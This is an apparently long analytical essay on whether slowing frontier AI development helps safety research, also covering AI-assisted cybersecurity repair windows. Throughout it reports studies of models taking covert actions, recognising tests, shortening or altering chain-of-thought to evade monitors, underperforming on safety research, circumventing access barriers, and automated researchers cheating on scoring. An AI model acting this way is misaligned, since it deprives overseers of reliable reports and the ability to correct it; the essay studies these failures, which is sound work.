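Researchers can still learn a good deal without waiting for stronger models, by looking for early versions of a failure or creating one on purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) described a joint study with Apollo of covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Both models tested were far weaker than Astra, but o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of tests and o4-mini in 8.7 percent. The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal, to sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Study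 cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Alignment training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also a little unfair to earlier work. By September 2024 Bowman could already cite Anthropic's studies of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide a harmful behaviour. In the same essay he predicted that later systems would reason strategically without writing anything down, and might use that reasoning to influence any test they recognised. He was right about the general problem two years early, though he couldn't have said how often it would happen or which methods would reduce it.

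### What carried over to the next model

Findings about one model stay useful for longer if they also apply to the next. The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is mixed on whether findings carry over.

Some of the training against bad behaviour seems to have carried over to new situations. Astra never attacked the planted flag, although OpenAI says it built no training tasks to imitate that test and only penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. Another test checks whether the model respects a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI wrote this test after training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers in training.

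The same training did not prevent Astra from doing much worse than its predecessor in AISI's test of supply-chain attacks. Clearer instructions cut the misbehaviour from 60 of 499 runs, when the description of the exercise didn't mention internet access, to 2 of 500, when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. That is encouraging, but the people who set a model's tasks may not always spell out the limits.

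OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 and o4-mini to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting, which cut covert actions to 0.4 percent in o3 and 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But The Decoder reports that some of the deception returned when the researchers gave a model further training aimed only at performance. Developers may have to repeat alignment work each time they make a model more capable.

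Interpretability has had at least one success on a newer model. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had internal patterns related to fake or suspicious content, and that these grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Even then, Transformer notes, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The experiment roughly separated real improvement from good behaviour under observation, which ordinary testing could not have done.

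### How a stronger model can be harder to study

In the 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo edited the models' reasoning to see whether the models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed mentions of being tested and rarer when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement from training may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

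Apollo ran into the same problem with Astra. In one of its exercises, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra's lower rate could be due to better alignment, but it could also be due to a better ability to recognise tests. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence for or against its alignment.

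Bad results have become ambiguous too. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes spotted actual errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the 29.2 percent means much less. But AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly claimed that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their task. AISI has begun further experiments to find out which explanation is right.

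Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra continue each one from the last step. Another AI model, asked to tell the real session from the replay, chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of these sessions, but the improvement was about the same when OpenAI left out every session in which either model mentioned one. This is better evidence than a contrived test, though OpenAI couldn't exclude any sessions in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

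Developers have also relied on evidence from a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Automated monitors read this text for signs of trouble. They are much less useful if the model can leave out the incriminating parts, so OpenAI measures how well a model can change its reasoning when told to. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express.

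Astra also needs its written reasoning less. AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can do without written reasoning may be about ten times longer than before. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write much less reasoning, which was sometimes enough to avoid detection. When researchers told it to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded.

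OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes these findings look less worrying. Most of them come from tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company considers Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but accepts that developers need ways to examine a model besides reading its reasoning. The trend continued in November with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

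OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The control increased during reinforcement learning, when a model learns by trial and error, and was associated with the ability to work without written reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't cause the increase by grading the reasoning directly, and it wants to know whether it can reverse it in future models. Researchers could hardly have studied this in GPT-5.5, which had almost no such control. But now that Astra exists, they need time to study it much more than they need its successor.

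They haven't had much of that time. Apollo's testing lasted three days, and for only two of them could it read the chain of thought with enough capacity to run many tests. It had no access at all to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, which is why it compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's. Apollo gave the short testing period, together with Astra's awareness, as its reason for drawing no firm conclusion. The older reply is at its most convincing here, because a slowdown that gave outside testers three months instead of three days would let them learn more without any advance in capability. (A slowdown that left the three days unchanged would add nothing to this part of the work.)

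### How many years would be enough?

Amodei's figure of an extra year or two and Lifland's figure of many years are both judgements. Lifland says his figure holds even if the companies use AI to speed up safety research, though he finds their plans for doing so vague.

Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. In September, Amodei hoped for a greatly reduced risk, which could still be a large one. Lifland wants nobody to build AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. But in November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that running a company well and being moderately careful will be enough for superintelligence.

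In his essay, written at Amodei's company, Bowman set a standard closer to Lifland's. He argued that before AI becomes substantially superhuman, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment", or some related problem whose solution also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He didn't say this would take many years. He expected AI systems to do much of the work, and whether a slowdown would deprive researchers of that help is a separate question.

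Both sides can cite each new failure as evidence. Amodei thinks the behaviour of current models shows how much researchers can learn from them. Nate Soares of MIRI drew the opposite lesson from Astra's poor work on safety research. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he said one wouldn't see such a surprise if only one or two alignment problems were left to fix. He has a point, since researchers who had nearly solved alignment should be finding fewer surprises, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly failed to flag this one. But researchers have to find a failure before they can fix it, and the number found so far doesn't show how many remain.

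Carlsmith wants enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, but he doesn't specify a number of years. He thinks the most important thing now is to have the option to restrain development if the evidence warrants it, which he calls "building the brakes". He distinguishes "red-lighting", a simple halt, from "green-lighting", permission to go on once developers have shown that they can do so safely. A halt achieves little unless alignment research continues during it. Green-lighting also depends on what he calls risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be.

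The loss of reliable tests therefore affects how a slowdown ends as well as what people learn during it. If a model can recognise its safety tests and keep its reasoning short when someone is reading it, a regulator can't be sure when to let development proceed. The slowdown could then continue after the real problem was solved, or end because the model passed a test it had recognised. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying at the launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, and that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment.

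### Does the safety yield rise or fall?

The safety yield combines several kinds of work, which stronger models affect differently. Finding failures gets easier as models become able to commit them, so that part of the yield rises. Amodei is right that researchers could not have studied much of this in 2023. Fixing failures shows no clear trend, since Astra improved on its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests but did worse in AISI's. Checking whether a fix has worked is getting harder, because models recognise the tests and can shorten or alter the reasoning that researchers rely on.

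The amount researchers can learn from studying a model most likely rises steeply once models can act as agents, then levels off. It may then fall unless methods such as interpretability replace what developers lose when they can no longer trust the model's written reasoning. This is a guess from a handful of models, most of them from one company. Companies also change their training methods from one model to the next, so some of the loss could come from how OpenAI trained Astra, and OpenAI may manage to reverse it.

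Researchers could also keep experimenting with GPT-5.5 after stronger models arrive, and its reasoning is much easier to trust. This work would become less useful only if its findings stopped applying to the models that are dangerous. AISI's test, in which GPT-5.5 never misbehaved, suggests that some findings wouldn't carry over.

In Gan's model, waiting for stronger models before pausing was clearly better only if the yield tripled along the way and half of the early knowledge went out of date. Half of early alignment knowledge may go out of date, but there is little sign that the yield will triple from here. If the yield instead peaks partway, the best time to slow down is near the peak, when models are capable enough to show serious failures and still write down enough of their reasoning for people to catch them. Astra's control over its own reasoning suggests that this period may not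 last much longer.

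## Would a slowdown take away the AI labour that safety research relies on?

Alignment researchers study AI models and also use them to write code for experiments, run the experiments, search the literature and, increasingly, suggest what to try next. If safety research now depends on this labour, slowing frontier AI could slow the research too.

During a pause, safety teams can still use the AI models they already have. Anthropic planned to do security and alignment work while it delayed its next model's main training run, according to the broadcaster WPXI. It had plenty of AI labour for this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that the company had finished since July. Safety researchers would go without the model after those, so their loss depends on how much better that model would have been at their work.

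### Useful enough to help, too weak to take over

Carlsmith described the plan behind this work in his 2025 essay *AI for AI Safety*. In one feedback loop, AI helps people build more capable AI, which then helps them more. In another, AI helps people make AI development safer by doing alignment research, forecasting risks and making it easier to restrain development when necessary. The plan succeeds if the safety loop keeps up with the capability loop. It needs AI labour because, as Carlsmith later put it, "human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow".

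He called the best conditions for this a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which models can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the safeguards in place. The top of the range depends partly on those safeguards, so better monitoring, for example, would let people use somewhat stronger models while staying within it.

The case for a slowdown is strongest when models can already help with safety research but aren't yet capable of the worst outcomes. A slowdown at that stage doesn't delay the helpful models, because they already exist. An earlier slowdown mostly postpones their help, and once models are more capable than this, every extra month of using them carries a risk of catastrophe.

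The range may not exist for every kind of work. A model could become a dangerous hacker before it became good at alignment theory, and then no level of capability would provide help with the theory without the hacking risk. Models also seem to be getting closer to the top of the range. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That is still far short of being able to disempower anyone.

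### What automated researchers have done

The most direct evidence that the plan can work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

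For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. They could see each other's results. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run.

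The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed. It combined three to five tests so that a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues hid one more test from the agents, and the top method improved the result on it for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues take the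 comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

A smaller experiment bears more directly on slowdowns because it used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, with roughly 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. If this works more generally, safety teams can use a weaker model they already have to align the next one. But Sonnet 5 was only two points below Opus 4.8 on a capability index, and the alignment score covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

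Better organisation also seems to help. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they could read each other's findings and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. Removing the literature survey cut the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so these differences may be partly chance. But people could keep making such improvements during a pause, since they don't require a new model.

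### When nobody can score the work automatically

Opus 4.8 did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for chips to run experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission, a method that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

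The agent did all the engineering without human help, but its judgement was poor. It came up with hypotheses much like the original authors', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

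A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, had nearly all these faults too. The evidence is still thin. There were only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and newer models may do better. But METR's *Notes* from March 2026 report a similar problem in programming, where project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code fixes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

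In both projects the agent finished with more than half its model budget unspent. Another month with the same model would probably have changed little. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, results kept improving as the agents tried more methods. So where researchers can score the work reliably, extra time with today's models can partly make up for not having better ones. The objection to a slowdown is stronger for open-ended research, where safety teams may need a better model before AI can contribute much beyond engineering. (The engineering help is still worth having, since it gives human researchers more time for the parts that need judgement.)

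### How the plan could fail

Safety research could fail even with plenty of AI labour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. The agents might be misaligned and sabotage the work. They might also fail to find a solution, but then people would know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, that even without sabotage the research contains serious errors that neither the agents nor the people notice. Developers would then build the next generation, wrongly believing it was safe.

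Errors of this kind are most likely where people can't easily check the answer. One example is how to supervise a model on tasks that its supervisors can't judge. An agent could propose a convincing solution, and no standard test would show whether it worked. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

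A slowdown helps with errors that careful checking would catch. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun and inspect, so human reviewers could easily become the bottleneck. Extra months would give them time to catch up. But if people can't tell good alignment research from bad however long they look, extra time may only make them more confident in bad research.

Time also helps people catch agents that cheat, if the agents leave traces. Through monitoring, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. The researchers caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with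 the scoring.

A more serious warning is that Astra underperformed, for unexplained reasons, on tasks labelled as safety research. METR also reports in its November 2026 notes that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests. A misaligned model with this ability could do good work on capabilities research while underperforming on safety research.

Even a fully cooperative model may help capability research more than safety research, because capability results are easier to score. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" for this reason. Their half-hour training runs let an agent try many ideas, but some of the most important failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. In a month, one machine can run 1,440 half-hour experiments or ten three-day experiments. More capable agents could choose better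 experiments, but they'd still have to wait three days for each result.

### How much faster capability research has become

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude leads. It rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models, so the index is far from independent.

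METR gave an outside assessment in November, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

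METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. AI contributes mostly by assisting people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

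Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model put their gain at around 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey was little evidence about risk, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own survey (2026), respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's staff, who know how often people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest figures of any group.

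Code output is another indirect measure. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree. He reasons that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have found ways to replace some of the other work with code.

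METR's twofold figure could still be too high. Infobae reports that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubling would be more alarming if each improvement led to a larger one without any more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for this. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how little compute they need to reach a given capability, and let C be capability. With compute and human labour fixed, growth in A speeds itself up if

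(effect of A on the rate of improvement in A) + (effect of C on that rate) × (effect of A on C) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other changes by 1 percent. Older industries have only the first term, which is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. AI adds the second term because better methods produce more capable models, which help find still better methods.

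They roughly estimate that the sum exceeds 1 if each extra point on a capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The gain has been about 9 percent a point since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. The 9 percent comes from reported gains among engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts, and the paper appeared before METR's report on Anthropic. The two findings are compatible, because research can move twice as fast with AI and still depend on growing supplies of people and compute.

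Together they strengthen the case for slowing down within the useful range. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, it crosses in one year a range that would have taken two. Halving its speed would only give safety researchers back the time they would have had at the earlier pace. As long as the loop isn't self-sustaining, limits on compute should still slow capability research. That could change soon, since METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this.

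### Does AI help capability research more than safety research?

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up safety research as a whole. METR could estimate the effect on capability research because the results of that research show up in models' scores. Chen's study shows that agents can find good fixes for some known failures, but it doesn't show how much faster people are solving alignment with AI's help.

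The missing figure matters because the protection gained at each level of capability is the safety yield divided by the speed of development. If AI has doubled the speed but raised the yield by only 50%, safety researchers learn 25% less at each level, and the company would have to slow down by 25% to make up the difference. If the yield has tripled, they learn 50% more at each level despite the faster development, and the objection that a slowdown would deprive them of better AI labour is stronger.

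There are reasons to expect either outcome. Safety research has few people, so cheap AI labour could make a larger proportional difference there. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a shortage of chips for experiments could limit how much AI labour adds to capability research, whereas some safety experiments, including Chen's, need very little compute.

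However, alignment is hard to score, errors may go undetected, and Astra did weaker work on safety research, though that may be true only of Astra. AI probably helps capability research more than alignment research at present, since its known successes in alignment are mostly on problems with clear tests. Shadow evaluations of unpublished alignment papers would help test this.

Better models might close this gap, which is a reason not to slow down too early. But a model with good enough judgement for open-ended alignment research could almost certainly do open-ended capability research too, which would bring the next dangerous model sooner. Unless the company slowed down at that point, its safety teams might have very little time to use the new AI labour.

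### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety research can speed up capability research. For example, alignment researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

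Several of the failures in Chen's study are also ordinary product defects. A customer wants a model that doesn't invent facts and admits when it's unsure. A model that stops exploiting flaws in its tests is also more reliable for the people using it to build its successor. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They didn't reject methods that increased it, so a safety method could pass this check and still make a model more capable.

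Research that measures danger can also spread capability. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

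Work that helps both safety research and AI development can still be worthwhile. If a new method raises the safety yield by 20 percent and speeds up development by 5 percent, researchers gain about 14 percent more protection at each level of capability. If the figures are reversed, they gain about 12 percent less. An enforced limit on the speed of development would make such methods safer to pursue, because they couldn't shorten the time at each level while the limit held. But a rival not bound by the limit could still use them to go faster.

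## Who gains in cybersecurity when the frontier slows?

Protection is easier to measure in cybersecurity than in alignment because people can count how many software flaws they find and how many they fix. AI has made finding flaws far faster, but fixing them has sped up much less because people still have to check, test and install the fixes. Most of a slowdown's effect on defenders would depend on this difference.

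### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something it should prevent, such as showing them another user's files. Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in the same way. After finding one, an attacker needs a working way to use it, called an exploit, and a single exploit may be enough, while defenders need to fix the program on every machine that runs it.

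First, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and report it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Then every user has to install it. A hospital may have to wait until it can safely switch a system off. Many programs are also built into other companies' products, which need their own updates. Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, calls the delay before those products are updated the "upstream patch gap", according to CyberScoop.

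| Step | Who does it | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Anyone with access to the software and a capable model | Much faster |
| Checking and reporting it | Security firms, or the software's owner | Few false alarms, but people still review most serious findings |
| Writing and testing the fix | Maintainers, often volunteers | AI can draft fixes; people decide whether to accept them |
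| Installing the fix | Every user | Little sign of a speed-up |

AI can already do the technical part of a repair quickly. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Without human help, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, taking about 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote fixes for 11. But the contest ended when a fix passed its tests, without a maintainer having to read it or a customer having to install it.

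Outside a contest, the same work takes much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical, the top two grades) in their own software, and that several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. In open-source software, a serious flaw that Mythos found took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

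By that May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company expected many more fixes soon because most of the reports were recent, but the backlog has since grown. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and to its knowledge maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Roughly 28,000 possible flaws still had to be reviewed or reported.

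The count covers a year of findings, so maintainers fixed about 52 a month. At that rate, they would need about seven years to fix the rest of the flaws already reported. That estimate is too high, because many reports are only months old and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Some reports that skipped outside review may also be false alarms. But even at three times that rate, fixing the rest would take more than two years.

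Organisations that own their code can move much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Amodei's November essay, as quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. That work took people as well as models, and Fortune reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April.

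Even a large company can fall behind on fixing software flaws. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May to discuss the flaws Mythos had found, which the company was struggling to fix fast enough.

The partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they don't show how many flaws remain or how many of those found would have been exploited. But a shortage of findings clearly isn't holding defenders back at the moment.

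### How fast attacks are improving

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of up to about 16 minutes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

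The test suite is also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task to compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a length.

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack in a simulated network. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first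 model to finish a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model started with access to these networks, and no defenders were working against it. The results therefore apply more to a small company with weak security than to a bank with a team watching for intruders. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

Attackers may also be able to put AI to use more easily than defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that they have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. An attacker doesn't need a maintainer's agreement or a maintenance window, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect.

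### The repair window

Defenders with early access to a model can use it before attackers have anything as good. Some of that time goes on repairs, and the rest is their repair window:

repair window = (date attackers get the capability − date defenders get it) − time to repair

The window is the time defenders have to find flaws and get them fixed before attackers have a model that could find the same flaws.

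One useful measure of when attackers will gain a capability is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the networks.

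A fairly quick repair takes about 59 days. That combines the two weeks in which maintainers fixed a serious flaw on average with the 45 days that the industry has customarily allowed for installing a fix before anyone publishes the details. The slower figure is 120 days, from the policy that Willis (2025) described for Project Zero, with up to 90 days to write a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Counting a month as 30 days gives these windows:

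| Time to repair | Window if attackers are 4 months behind | Window if attackers are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 59 days | 61 days | 151 days |
| 120 days | None | 90 days |

If repairs take 120 days and attackers are four months behind, defenders can only fix in time the flaws they find on the first day. When the defenders' lead shrinks, the time left to find flaws shrinks by a larger proportion, because repairs take as long as before. At the short end of AISI's range, the lead fell by a third, from six months to four. With 59-day repairs, the time left to find flaws halved, from 121 days to 61.

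Many flaws probably take longer to repair than these times. The two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers had fixed, and the 45 days and 30 days are conventions, which many users don't meet. Repairs also include time in the queue, which may be long, judging by the dashboard. But the lead may also be longer for the newest capabilities. AISI warns that its comparison, which used models from before Mythos, doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

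Attackers who get round a closed model's safeguards can use it on the day it comes out, without waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. Defenders then have no lead unless they had access before release. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers face few obstacles. The safeguards on the open-weight models AISI tested gave little protection, and a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

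Project Zero and Anthropic are now trying to shorten repairs. From January 2027, Anthropic will usually publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Both think that a flaw one person has found is now likely to be found soon by someone else, and attackers can also use AI to work out the flaw from the fix itself. (In 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) went the other way, leaving its deadlines open by default because complex flaws might take longer to fix.)

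A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers without giving them more time to work. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The article also cites the security company VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it still promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle and has given them 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the old deadline.

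### What a slowdown does to the window

Suppose the frontier companies delay their next model by three months while open-weight developers keep to their schedule. Defenders would have no more time to find and fix the flaws that today's models can find, because they already have those models and attackers would get equivalents on the same date as without the delay.

For flaws that only the next model can find, the delay shortens the window between defenders finishing a repair and attackers getting an open-weight equivalent of the model. Defenders get the model three months later, but attackers still get theirs on the original date. If repairs take 59 days, cutting a seven-month lead to four shortens the window from 151 days to 61. A four-month lead falls to one month, so attackers could use a flaw about 29 days before the repair was finished, even if defenders found it on the first day.

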